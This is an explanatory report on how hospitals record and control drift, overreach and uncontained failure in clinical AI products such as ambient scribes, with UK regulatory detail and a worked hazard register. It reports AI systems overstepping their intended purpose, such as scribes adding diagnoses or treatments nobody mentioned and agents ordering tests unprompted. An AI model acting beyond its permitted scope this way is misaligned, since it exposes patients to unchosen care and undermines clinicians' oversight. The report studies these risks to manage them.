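# Drift, overreach and uncontained failure in deployed clinical AI: how risk registers describe them and how they are controlled

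## Clinical language models, the three kinds of failure and who must watch for them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, such as an answer, a summary or a letter in a particular style. Hospitals and clinics now buy products that contain these models, and staff use these products to write up consultations, summarise long patient records, answer patients' messages and, in some places, help decide on a diagnosis or treatment.

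A hospital's tests before a product goes live show how it behaves at that time. Afterwards the patients change, the supplier changes the model, and staff get used to the output and read it less closely. The hospital therefore has three kinds of failure to watch for: performance can change over time (drift), output can go beyond the product's intended use (overreach), and an error can spread to other records or patients before anyone stops it (uncontained failure).

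### The products in use

An ambient scribe (also called ambient voice technology in the NHS) records a consultation through a microphone and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Many scribes do much more. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists functions including drafting referral letters, linking terms to clinical codes, filling in fields of the health record and suggesting tasks such as scheduling.

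Record summarisers work from documents. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has one for discharge summaries called Safe Summarisation. Patient-facing assistants, such as the company Numan's weight-management assistant, deal directly with patients. Both products took part in the trials behind the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. Decision-support tools propose a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. Agents act in the record, for instance by filing a note or ordering a blood test without waiting for a clinician to confirm.

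Staff use of these tools varies widely, even within one hospital. Arnett, the editor of the trade magazine *24×7*, reported in 2026 that staff at Stanford Medicine Children's Health had used an internal chatbot around 350,000 times in about a year and a half. In a study of its early use, 5% of the users accounted for half of the conversations. Stanford also tested a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, with 61 clinicians over 11 months. Paediatric clinicians used the draft for about 13% of messages and obstetric clinicians for roughly 18%, so a tool can be described as "adopted" even when clinicians discard most of its drafts. These figures come from early adopters and do not indicate a national rate.

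ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Its staff asked chatbots whether a return electrode for electrosurgery could go over a patient's shoulder blade and got a yes from several, although that placement can increase the risk of burns.

### Drift, overreach and uncontained failure

In a hypothetical hospital group, an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes a day, and 1% of them contain a clinically important error. These illustrative figures give a baseline of ten faulty notes a day. The clinicians who sign the notes should catch some of them.

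*Model drift* is a change over time in how well a deployed system performs. Suppose the group opens a clinic in a district where many patients speak English as a second language, and the scribe begins to get doses wrong. The error rate gradually rises from 1% to 2%, from ten bad notes in the day's thousand to twenty, without a crash or an alarm.

*Overreach* is output or action beyond the product's intended purpose. For example, a patient describes chest tightness when climbing stairs, nobody in the room mentions angina, and the product writes "likely angina, consider a beta blocker" in the draft note. The suggestion may well be right, but it is still overreach, because the group bought and tested the product for writing down what people said and does not know how often its diagnoses are correct.

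*Uncontained failure* is an error that reaches other patients, records, systems or sites before anyone detects and stops it. For example, the scribe drafts 10 mg where the doctor said 1 mg, and the wrong dose goes from the note into the medication list, then into a discharge letter, and then into the family doctor's system. Correcting the note leaves the wrong dose in the other three places. Whether an error spreads like this depends on how many places the text flows to and whether a person checks it on the way, and has little to do with how severe the original slip was. Fluent text makes the problem worse. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a general engineering taxonomy of fifteen ways language-model systems fail, Vinay (2025) points out that downstream tools work on fabricated content without any error signal.

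Drift is a standard term, but "overreach" and "uncontained failure" are not, and a search of a hospital's risk register will probably find neither. A risk register is a maintained list of hazards with their causes, effects, ratings, controls and owners; in NHS clinical safety work it is called a hazard log. The MHRA calls overreach "scope drift", which is confusing because it concerns what the product does, not how well it does it. Overreach is also called functionality creep or off-label use. Off-label use is narrower because it means that a person uses a product for something the manufacturer did not intend, whereas an AI scribe can overreach without anyone asking it to. The nearest terms for uncontained failure are systemic failure and cascading failure. Vinay uses "cascading failure" for one erroneous output that spreads through the components that depend on it.

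### Four causes of drift

It helps to write down where the harm in a signed note comes from. Let *x* be what goes into the system, meaning the audio and whatever it draws from the record. Let *f* be the model together with its prompt and settings, *u* what the clinician does with the draft, and *y* the note that ought to have resulted. If *L* scores how bad a discrepancy is, the group's performance is

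the average, over all consultations, of *L*( *u*( *f*(*x*) ), *y* ).

Four things in that expression can move.

The mix of inputs can change, which specialists call data drift. New accents, a new specialty or a moved microphone all alter the inputs. NHS England specifically warns about accents, dialects, speech disorders and microphone position.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the right answer, and it can happen while the inputs look the same. Suppose a tool sorts patients' messages by urgency and treats mild nausea as something that can wait. The hospital then starts many patients on a new drug for which nausea is the first sign of a dangerous reaction. Messages from these patients that mention mild nausea should now be ranked as urgent, even though they read the same as before.

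A version change is any replacement or adjustment of the model, prompt, reference data or settings, whether or not it is announced. Many suppliers build on another company's model, and firms in the Airlock trials told the MHRA that such models can shift in ways that are hard to trace to a single event. Vinay describes another cause of decline, in which systems cut the text short or fall back on a weaker model to save computing costs. No alert is given, so users notice the decline long before monitoring detects it.

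Users' behaviour can change too. People who have seen hundreds of good drafts tend to scrutinise the next one less, a pattern that delegates at the MHRA's workshops raised. Users may also learn to type instructions into the scribe and ask it to do more than it was sold to do.

The expression shows what a given precaution covers. A hospital that persuades its supplier to freeze the model version keeps only *f* fixed. A monthly audit of raw drafts can detect the first three causes but not the fourth, because the drafts stay as good as before while the signed notes get worse.

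### How the failures combine

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight, and 2% of the notes, twenty a day, now end with a treatment that nobody mentioned in the consultation. Clinicians delete most of these lines, but after a year of signing good notes they no longer always read to the end, so they miss one in four. A letter template copies the end of the note into the referral. As a result, five referrals a day recommend a treatment that no doctor chose, and the specialists take it for the referring doctor's plan. If nobody notices for two weeks, the hospital will have sent seventy of these letters. Going back to the old model prevents more of them but does not correct those already sent.

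The supplier could have interrupted that chain of events by announcing the update, the hospital by testing it or preventing the template from copying unread text, and the clinician by reading the last line. Which of them was obliged to act is both a legal and a practical question.

### Intended purpose and the guidance of July 2026

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, who uses it and how its output is to be used. Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the evidence of intended purpose is the labelling, the instructions for use and the promotional material. A product intended for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease is a medical device, but use in a hospital does not make a product one.

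On 29 July 2026 the MHRA explained how this test applies to scribes. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) contains nine worked examples, five of which fall outside device law. These are products that only

- transcribe a consultation,
- summarise it,
- arrange its content as structured data, such as a list of current medications,
- suggest clinical codes, or
- draft a letter or discharge summary.

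In each case a clinician reviews the result, and the product is not meant to add clinical suggestions. For example, a coding tool may match a condition that someone named aloud to its code, but it may not infer an unstated diagnosis from the rest of the conversation.

The other four examples are devices. One offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses or treatments. Another combines dictation with test results and recommends a diagnosis. A third is an agent that files its own transcript, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. The last has the same functions as the summarising scribe and is a device only because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" will not keep a product out of device law if the sales material implies otherwise.

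An AI scribe intended only to take notes can sometimes produce a diagnosis. The MHRA accepts that generative products may perform outside their intended purpose "with or without explicit user prompting". It expects manufacturers to prevent this through design first and to treat warnings as the weakest measure. But unintended output does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose, so a scribe can remain a note-taking tool in law even if it oversteps that purpose every day.

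Doctors' organisations objected quickly. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that selecting what is important enough for a scribe's summary is already a judgement that can influence care. It also fears that similar tools will face different rules depending on how they are marketed, and that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates were dismayed that clinicians must judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. The industry body techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity of the guidance, which it presented as an account of how existing law applies.

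The college is right about what summarising involves, and the MHRA soundly interprets a law based on a product's purpose rather than its effect. In October 2025 NHS England required suppliers on its scribe registry to hold Class I device status, as the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news* records. Class I is the lowest class and requires no certification by an outside body. Experts advising the MHRA noted that nobody verifies a Class I manufacturer's statement of intended purpose when the device enters the market. Hospitals therefore lost little independent checking. The more serious loss is post-market surveillance, the manufacturer's legal duty to monitor a device once it is in use, and its duty to report serious incidents.

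### Who is responsible for what

NHS England describes the duties of the supplier and of the deployer, which is the hospital, clinic or health system that puts the product into use. Only some of these duties depend on whether the product is a medical device. Two NHS clinical safety standards apply either way, DCB0129 to the supplier and DCB0160 to the deployer.

| | Product is a medical device | Product is not a medical device |
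|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Meets DCB0129, runs post-market surveillance, corrects faults, reports serious incidents to the MHRA | Meets DCB0129; any further monitoring depends on the contract and the registry's terms |
| Deployer | Meets DCB0160 with a safety case, hazard log and monitoring of its own; reports concerns to the MHRA and through its incident system | Same safety case, log and monitoring; reports through its incident system |
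| Clinician | Reviews and approves output before anyone acts on it | Same |
| MHRA | Regulates the product | Has no remit |
| Care Quality Commission | Inspects the care service that uses the product | Same |

The deployer's row hardly changes, but the hospital's monitoring, which is a second check on a device, may be the only systematic monitoring of a plain scribe apart from whatever the supplier has agreed to do. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their data independently of the manufacturer in both cases. It also warns that a hospital, which cannot delegate its duty of care to the patient, may end up liable for a patient's injury if no other party is clearly liable or the supplier lacks sufficient cover.

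On the day the guidance came out, NHS England and the MHRA wrote jointly to the chief executives of NHS trusts. In the letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they ask boards to assure themselves that staff review output before relying on it, that somebody monitors risks continuously, and that the organisation has a process for spotting new functions that might turn the product into a medical device. They also ask for contracts that give the hospital rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". Without those rights, a hospital may not even be entitled to know about the overnight change in the example.

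The letter's signatories tell hospitals to buy scribes that connect to the electronic patient record, and they expect these products to move on to ordering medicines and tests. Integration prevents copy-and-paste mistakes and notes filed under the wrong patient. But it also gives a bad draft a more direct route to every system that reads the record, and makes it more likely that an update will turn a note-taking tool into a medical device.

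### The United States and the European Union

The United States draws a similar line by statute. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for a hospital's administrative support is not a device, and neither is decision support for professionals if it meets several conditions, including that they can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration regulates the rest. The European Union has added an AI law, the AI Act of 2024, on top of its device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends the Act and postpones its rules for high-risk systems, which matter most here. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's own list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Transparency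 duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The device rules may change again, because on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that the AI Act and device law duplicate, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. That is a negotiating position and not yet law.

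### The AI Airlock

British rules are also likely to change. The MHRA set up an independent commission in 2025, and 73% of respondents to its call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The commission's recommendations include staged authorisation for new models and continuous monitoring of devices in real use, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has yet to respond.

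Much of the practical evidence behind this debate comes from the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that the MHRA launched in spring 2024. It is a supervised setting where companies and the regulator test how existing rules work on real products. Four products went through the pilot. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants, including the scribe TORTUS and tools for eye disease, skin cancer and pathology. Some candidates tested their products on data or in live settings, while others only worked through scenarios in workshops with clinicians, regulators and engineers.

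The Airlock's findings should be read with some caution because there are few case studies, manufacturers investigated their own products, and the reports are not formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. They still deserve attention because they include measurements from products in real clinical use, which are rare. For example, TORTUS overreached by producing out-of-scope content in about 39% of real-world notes when it ran without active guardrails, the technical checks that block or remove unwanted output. A third phase, announced on 6 October 2026, focuses on post-market surveillance and on oversight throughout a device's life.

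## Recording the hazards in a risk register

Hospital staff need to record drift, overreach and uncontained failure as separate hazards, rate each one and put someone in charge of it. NHS staff do this in the hazard log. Hospitals rarely monitor a hazard that nobody has recorded, and a hazard's rating largely determines how much time and money it gets.

### What an entry contains

An entry starts with the hazard, a situation that could harm a patient, and lists its causes and effect separately. If an AI scribe drafts 10 mg where the doctor said 1 mg, the hazard is a wrong dose in the clinical note. The cause may be a badly placed microphone, an unfamiliar accent or a new model. The effect is that the patient takes ten times the intended dose. Nobody can rate an entry that just reads "AI hallucination", because it gives only a cause and not what happens to whom.

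The entry then lists the existing controls, such as the clinician's reading of the draft. The assessor rates the severity of the harm and its likelihood with those controls working, lists further controls, and rates the hazard again to get the residual risk. The entry ends with a review date and an owner, who needs the authority to act on the hazard as well as to report it.

Likelihood in a hazard log normally means the likelihood of harm, which can be far lower than the likelihood of a fault. Hospitals that use Concentric's *DCB0160 clinical safety case report*, a template from the supplier of a digital consent product, rate each hazard by how likely it is to harm a patient given the controls already in place. A fault that happens ten times a day can therefore score low if clinicians catch it nearly every time. The entry should state the assumption about how carefully clinicians read, because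 the score depends on it.

### The NHS standards and their scoring matrix

Under DCB0129, the supplier keeps a hazard log, writes a clinical safety case report and appoints a clinical safety officer, who must currently be a registered health or care professional. Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for its own wards, staff and computer systems. The two logs overlap where the supplier transfers a control, leaving a safeguard such as staff training to the hospital. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, an NHS-format document for ordinary referral software, lists 34 potential hazards, and its assessors classed nine of them as matters of implementation. A hospital that does not read such a report will not know which safeguards it is expected to provide. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the supplier must give the hospital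 the report.

According to the service, the standards do not cover software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or a standalone software device that is not part of a health IT system. A scribe that writes into the patient record falls under both standards.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This is a weaker legal duty than "mandatory" suggests. Parliament has since changed it to "must comply" and allowed it to be extended to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use the new powers only when it revises the standards.

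Assessors score a hazard by looking up its severity and likelihood in a grid. The grid below comes from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

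A hazard rated 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the hospital must eliminate or control it. A hazard rated 3 is undesirable and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A hazard rated 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit, and one rated 1 needs no further action.

The severity classes depend on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several. A severe injury from which the patient should soon recover is "considerable" if it affects one person and "major" if it affects more than one. A single death is also "major", and multiple deaths are "catastrophic". This is the only part of the grid that accounts for the number of patients affected, so an assessor who pictures a single patient while rating an AI scribe will tend to rate the hazard one class too low.

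### ISO 14971 and failure mode and effects analysis

ISO 14971 is the international standard that medical device manufacturers use to manage risk. Like the NHS standards, it requires them to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, control the risk, and check what risk remains. It covers harm to users as well as patients, and it does not require a clinical safety officer. The practical difference for a hospital is that the manufacturer may keep its ISO 14971 file private and has to disclose only the residual risks, for example in the instructions for use. A supplier with a complete ISO 14971 file still has to produce the DCB0129 report if that standard applies.

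Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering technique for finding hazards in the first place. A team walks through a process step by step (the microphone picks up speech, the model drafts, the clinician signs, the record copies) and asks at each step what could fail, why, and with what result. It then gives each failure a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability.

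Each factor usually runs from 1 to 10. A detectability of 10, the worst score, means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. Suppose a team rates the wrong dose 8 for severity and 4 for occurrence, and gives it 3 for detectability because clinicians read the drafts closely. The product is 96. A year later the clinicians are skimming the drafts, so the team raises detectability to 7 and the product becomes 224, although the scribe makes no more mistakes than before. In the NHS grid, this decline in checking shows up only if someone remembers to raise the likelihood.

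A well-known flaw of the formula is that it multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. A rare and fairly visible fatal error (10 × 2 × 2) scores 40, the same as a common nuisance that is harder to spot (2 × 4 × 5). The technique also considers one failure at a time, so it can easily miss a chain such as the new model, the inattentive reader and the letter template that together sent out bad referrals in the earlier example. It works better for finding entries for the log than for ranking them.

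### How published assessments describe the three failures

Overreach is the best described of the three hazards. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes warns that these products "may introduce new functions unintentionally" and that a user's instructions can inadvertently lead to output that "goes beyond the product's intended purpose". Its examples of such output include prompts to take action and feedback on the practitioner's performance. The two warnings belong in the log as separate causes, because locking the templates blocks a user's instructions but does not stop a model from adding advice unprompted.

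In Australia, overreach can also have a legal effect. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) warns that certain output may require a product to be registered as a therapeutic good, even if the software was never meant to produce it. The MHRA, by contrast, does not treat unintended output as a new purpose in itself. 24x7 reported that ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots as its top hazard for 2026, which concerns the user's part in overreach. The ranking helps a hospital decide which hazards to look for, but it does not provide causes, controls or scores for a register entry.

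NHS documents rarely describe drift clearly, but the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Risks in large language models* does. It divides "degradation of model performance over time" into three types. Model drift covers data drift, concept drift and outdated information. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill through new training, as when a model trained further on general text gets worse at medical diagnosis. Model collapse is the slow loss of variety in models that learn from other models' text, which the directorate considers a long-term concern. A hospital cannot see forgetting or collapse happen, because both occur during the supplier's training. The effect it encounters is that some notes are worse after a version change.

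NHS England tells hospitals to make sure that performance holds up over time, but it puts this under monitoring, not in its list of AI scribe risks to mitigate. The listed risks are inaccurate or incomplete documentation, overreliance, poor fit with clinical work and effects on the consultation, all of which can occur on the first day of use. A hospital that copied the list into its log would have no entry for drift.

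Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, attributes this gap to the standards, which do not define how a hazard log should record evidence of drift. Gigiu proposes using explanation techniques, which estimate which parts of the input led to a result, and tracking whether those explanations change over time. The worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system. For an AI scribe, comparing a sample of notes with the recordings is more direct because it measures errors in the notes.

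Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues more broadly that the standards date from an era of predictable software with fixed logic. NHS England's own focus groups partly agreed, with all eleven identifying AI governance as one of the missing areas. Participants also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after a system goes live.

Uncontained failure gets the least coverage of the three hazards, and none of these assessments has a category for an error that spreads. The nearest item in the scribe guidance is a question for hospitals to ask suppliers about whether the user has manual control over what goes into other downstream systems. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* also comes close, since its tiers depend partly on whether staff can reverse a decision based on the model's output.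 Reversibility is worth checking for every place a note is sent, because a letter that another hospital has already acted on is harder to correct than a medication list.

The revision of the standards may leave the gap open. NHS England consulted on them from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In an optional part of the questionnaire on guidance and wider support, NHS England asks about AI and about risks that pass from one system to another, but it says that changes to the standards themselves will probably come from the answers to a different part.

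Some authors classify uses of a model instead of its failures. Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026), in *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice*, sort them into four tiers:

- low risk, such as scheduling appointments or drafting public information for human review,
- moderate risk, such as summarising records or helping with documentation,
- high risk, such as recommending a treatment or writing a discharge summary, and
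- critical risk, such as prescribing or diagnosing autonomously.

Safeguards increase with the tier. Moderate-risk uses need a clinician's confirmation, training, audit logs and periodic review. Only high-risk uses also need continuous monitoring and change control for model updates. But the same scribe can do moderate-risk work when it drafts a clinic note and high-risk work when it turns that text into a discharge summary, and one model update can degrade both. A hospital would do better to apply the stricter safeguards to the whole product. The scheme, which Mohammad and colleagues published as a comment, is an untested proposal and does not use formal probability scores.

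Hospitals have few finished entries to copy. Concentric's template summarises 14 hazards, six moderate and eight low, but like the referral report it covers a different kind of software. NHS England promised example hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026 in its scribe guidance, but by May its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* gave the date as "throughout 2026 and 2027".

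### Rating drift by speed, size, cause and impact

The ordinary grid suits a hazard that is either present or absent, but drift varies in degree and speed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to rate drift using four judgements. The review, from Brunel University and the MHRA, sets out the consensus of an expert group that the MHRA hosted.

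Velocity is how fast performance changes and in which direction. Abrupt drift takes days or weeks, while gradual drift might take five to ten years. An unexpected improvement also needs investigation, because it means something has changed.

Magnitude is the size of the change. It has no universal unit, so each product needs its own, such as a fall in accuracy or the number of patients who would receive different treatment.

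The cause of a problem determines the repair, and it may lie outside the AI product. In one case described in the review, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI model.

Impact is the harm a hazard causes. The group looks first at diagnosis, treatment and patient safety, but also considers legal duties, data protection, fairness between groups of patients, and the burden on the service. A small average change can matter a great deal if it falls entirely on one group of patients.

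Rotalinti and colleagues link these ratings to action through two thresholds. The warning threshold signals increasing concern, and the action threshold triggers an intervention. The response should depend on the speed and size of the drift. A sudden, large change in a triage tool may justify suspending it at once, while a slow, small one may only need closer monitoring and a planned correction.

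For example, suppose the scribe's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, either overnight after a version change or steadily over six months as a new clinic fills up. The two cases can easily get the same score on the ordinary grid, since the final error rate and the possible injury are the same. But the overnight change produces 1,800 additional faulty drafts in the first 180 days, about twice as many as the steady climb. It calls for a return to the old version, which would not help with the steady climb, where the work needed is on accents and microphones.

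The group gives no numerical thresholds for the rating, because these depend on the product and its use. It also had prediction models in mind. A sepsis score has one output to compare with what happened to the patient, whereas a note has dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong. The review's list of causes doesn't include a supplier replacing the whole model. The closest entry is a manufacturer moving a decision threshold, so the hospital has to add version changes itself.

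### Three entries for the example scribe

The hospital group in the running example uses its scribe in outpatient clinics at several sites. The scribe's intended purpose is to transcribe and summarise consultations and draft letters. A clinician signs each note, and the record system then copies medicines and plans from it into the medication list and outgoing letters.

All the figures are illustrative. Ten of each day's 1,000 drafts are faulty. Clinicians miss one in four of these, so they sign about 900 faulty notes a year. One in 1,000 of those notes leads to a severe injury from which the patient soon recovers. The group should therefore expect about one such injury a year even if nothing gets worse.

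The group scores likelihood as the chance that the harm happens anywhere in its hospitals within a year. The numbers in the table come from the NHS grid.

| | Drift | Overreach | Uncontained failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Signed notes contain more clinically important errors than at launch | A signed note contains a diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned | An error in a signed note reaches other records, patients or sites before anyone stops it |
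| Cause | New patients, moved microphones, a version change, less careful reading | The model adds advice unprompted, a user types instructions, or the supplier turns on a function | The record system copies text automatically; one faulty update reaches every site |
| Effect on patients | Wrong dose or overlooked symptom | Treatment that no clinician chose, or a diagnosis missed because the case looks settled | Several patients get a wrong dose, or one keeps getting it after the note is corrected |
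| Existing controls | Clinician reads and signs; supplier reports quarterly | Clinician reads and signs; supplier's guardrail | Clinician reads and signs |
| Severity, likelihood, score | Major, medium, 3 | Considerable, high, 3 | Major, high, 4 |
| Further controls | Weekly audit of 200 consultations against the audio; contract requires notice of version changes | Locked templates; a filter on the plan section | Separate confirmation before a medicine enters the list; an off switch for each site; a map of where the text goes |
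| Measurable trigger | In four weeks' audits, 12 faulty drafts (warning), or 16 faulty drafts or 6 faulty signed notes (action) | One such signed note, or four such drafts in a weekly audit | The same error in three patients' notes or at two sites within 24 hours, or a wrong copy still in use 24 hours after someone corrects the note |
| Residual risk | Considerable, low, 2 | Considerable, low, 2 | Major, low, 3 |
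| Owner | Head of clinical audit | Chief clinical information officer | Deputy medical director |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, and at every version change | 1 February 2027, and at every new function | 1 February 2027, and whenever another system starts to read the notes |

The real register would list the name of the person in each post beside the job title, along with a deputy to cover holidays. The clinical safety officer keeps the log and checks the scores but owns none of the three hazards, because each owner must be able to order the remedy. The deputy medical director, for instance, can switch off the scribe at a site without waiting for a committee.

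The drift trigger counts faulty drafts and faulty signed notes separately, so that the audit also detects less careful reading of drafts before signing. In 800 consultations, the group would normally expect eight faulty drafts and two faulty signed notes. Setting such thresholds without causing constant false alarms is a statistical problem to be handled as part of the monitoring.

The drift score falls from 3 to 2 because the audit detects a rise in the scribe's error rate sooner, although it doesn't prevent the errors themselves. If the error rate doubles and nobody notices for a year, clinicians sign about 900 additional faulty notes and the expected injuries rise from one to two, which makes the severity major. If the audit catches the change within four weeks, clinicians sign about 70 additional faulty notes, and another injury becomes unlikely.

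Uncontained failure has an initial risk score of 4, so the group cannot go live until it has added controls. These lower the score only to 3, because one bad update could still injure several people. The deputy medical director must therefore record why reducing the risk further is impractical. One possible reason is that having a second person read every letter would use up most of the time the scribe saves.

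The overreach score is the least certain. The group can count the unrequested suggestions in its audit, but it has no figures for how often they lead a clinician to a wrong decision. Until it has them, the score of "low" is a guess, which is why the review date is early.

### How a low likelihood score can hide many patients

The weakest part of this method is its use of "likelihood", because the score depends on whether the assessor considers a single note, a year or a whole contract. In the example, one note in 400,000 leads to a severe injury. For a single note that chance is negligible, and the score is 2, which is tolerable. Over a year the group should expect about one injury, so the likelihood is high and the score is 3. Over a three-year contract it should expect nearly three, which makes injuries to several patients likely and raises the score to 4, which is unacceptable, although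 the scribe has not changed.

This also happens with real scoring guides. Many trusts score a risk by multiplying its consequence by its likelihood, each rated from 1 to 5. In East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Appendix 6 Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), likelihood is a frequency, and the top band's example is an event once in four days. In United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *Item 13.1 Appendix IV Risk Scoring Guide* (2018), it is a probability, and 1% lies on the border between the second and third bands. With a moderate consequence of 3, the scribe's ten faulty notes a day score 15 out of 25 by frequency but 6 or 9 by probability. HSC Business Services Organisation (2026), which serves the health system in Northern Ireland, lets organisations choose either measure and suggests probability especially for time-limited risks, which do not include a scribe in daily use.

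A low published error rate can also make a hazard look smaller than it is. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the researcher Topaz put the rate of hallucinations in AI scribes' notes at around 1 to 3% and pointed out that this sounds low until one multiplies it by millions of encounters.

A score that moves from 6 to 15 with the choice of unit does not reliably sort hazards into those that a ward can handle and those that need the board's attention. East London's trust uses its scores for this sorting and states that they are not meant as a precise mathematical measure of risk. A rough score is enough for that purpose, but counting per note always errs in the same direction, making a product with many users look safer.

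This is easy to fix. Each entry can give the number of notes a year, the estimated error rate, the share of errors that clinicians miss and the number of patients the hospital expects to be harmed, followed by the score. Anyone who doubts the score can then see which assumption to dispute. But good estimates will be scarce for some time. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature. Until those routes work, a lack of reported incidents is poor evidence for a low score.

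### Scores that go out of date, and models without a fixed use

A score also describes one version of a product at one time. Concentric's template calls for hospitals to repeat the hazard analysis at least once a year, which is reasonable for software that behaves the same every day. If a supplier replaces a scribe's model the week after the review, then for the next 51 weeks the log may contain a rating of a version no longer in use.

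Reviews triggered by events solve part of this problem. The three entries above reopen whenever the system has a new version, function or connection, regardless of the date. Each entry should also record the version that the assessor rated. But a hospital does not always learn of a change, so the entries also need triggers based on results. For example, sixteen faulty drafts in four weeks reopen the relevant entry, even if nobody knows the cause.

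Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a deeper objection in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). They use the term "forward-walking" for the way manufacturers usually manage risk under the European Union's device law: define the intended use, estimate the risks of that use, control them, then monitor. The later steps all depend on the first. They argue that this first step is unstable for a model that can respond to almost any request, because the user's wording partly determines what the product does.

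One example is a tool that helps family doctors spot suspected lung cancer in X-rays. One doctor asks it to look for cancer, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it responds by comparing several lung diseases. The tool is now being used for a wider purpose than its maker assessed, although nobody has altered the software.

When a manufacturer cannot estimate how often a new kind of software fault will cause harm, the usual practice is to score the fault on severity alone. Onitiu and colleagues describe two bad outcomes of doing this for fabricated text. If the manufacturer assumes the worst case, every use of the tool looks unacceptable. If it treats fabrication as a normal and mostly harmless feature, it underestimates the fabrications that matter. Further training does not solve this, since it can reduce obvious falsehoods and still leave plausible ones, such as a symptom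 that fits the diagnosis but that the patient never had.

The paper's proposed remedy is to work backward from what the model can do in a given kind of language task to an intended use that the manufacturer can defend. The manufacturer must establish which questions the model can answer safely and how users must phrase them. It must also establish which remaining risks are tolerable for which task, and which risks are inherent in the model and need monitoring at scale once the product is in use. The paper presents this method as a complement to existing risk management. It acknowledges that the method depends on information from the companies that build the underlying models, and that device manufacturers often lack this information. The paper does not try the method on a real product.

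A hospital is better placed than the manufacturer to measure how often fabrication occurs in its own clinics, because it uses the scribe for a narrow job and can check the drafts against the recordings. It can then assess the risk by frequency as well as severity, so the argument about over- and underestimation is much weaker for ordinary note-taking errors.

The argument still applies to overreach, because no one can list everything that a general-purpose model might add to a note. The register entry above needs no list because it defines the hazard as any diagnosis, test or treatment that nobody mentioned. An auditor with the recording can apply that definition even to a suggestion that no one foresaw. The hospital can also borrow from the backward approach when it buys the product, by asking the supplier which tasks it has tested, with what kinds of patients and which instructions. The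 hospital logs anything missing from the answer as untested use, and can leave those functions switched off.

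## Detecting drift in patients, data and outcomes

Most methods for detecting drift were developed for prediction models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A prediction model gives one number per patient, and the hospital usually learns later whether the event happened. Staff can therefore choose what to track, set a reference period and thresholds, and investigate when a figure crosses a threshold. Free text needs other measures too, but once auditors have counted an AI scribe's faulty notes, staff can chart the counts in the same way.

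### The reference period, and models that were poor from the start

The reference period is a period of ordinary use that staff compare with all later use. Its data has to come from the hospital's own patients, and somebody has to check that the results are good enough, because a drift chart shows only change from the reference period.

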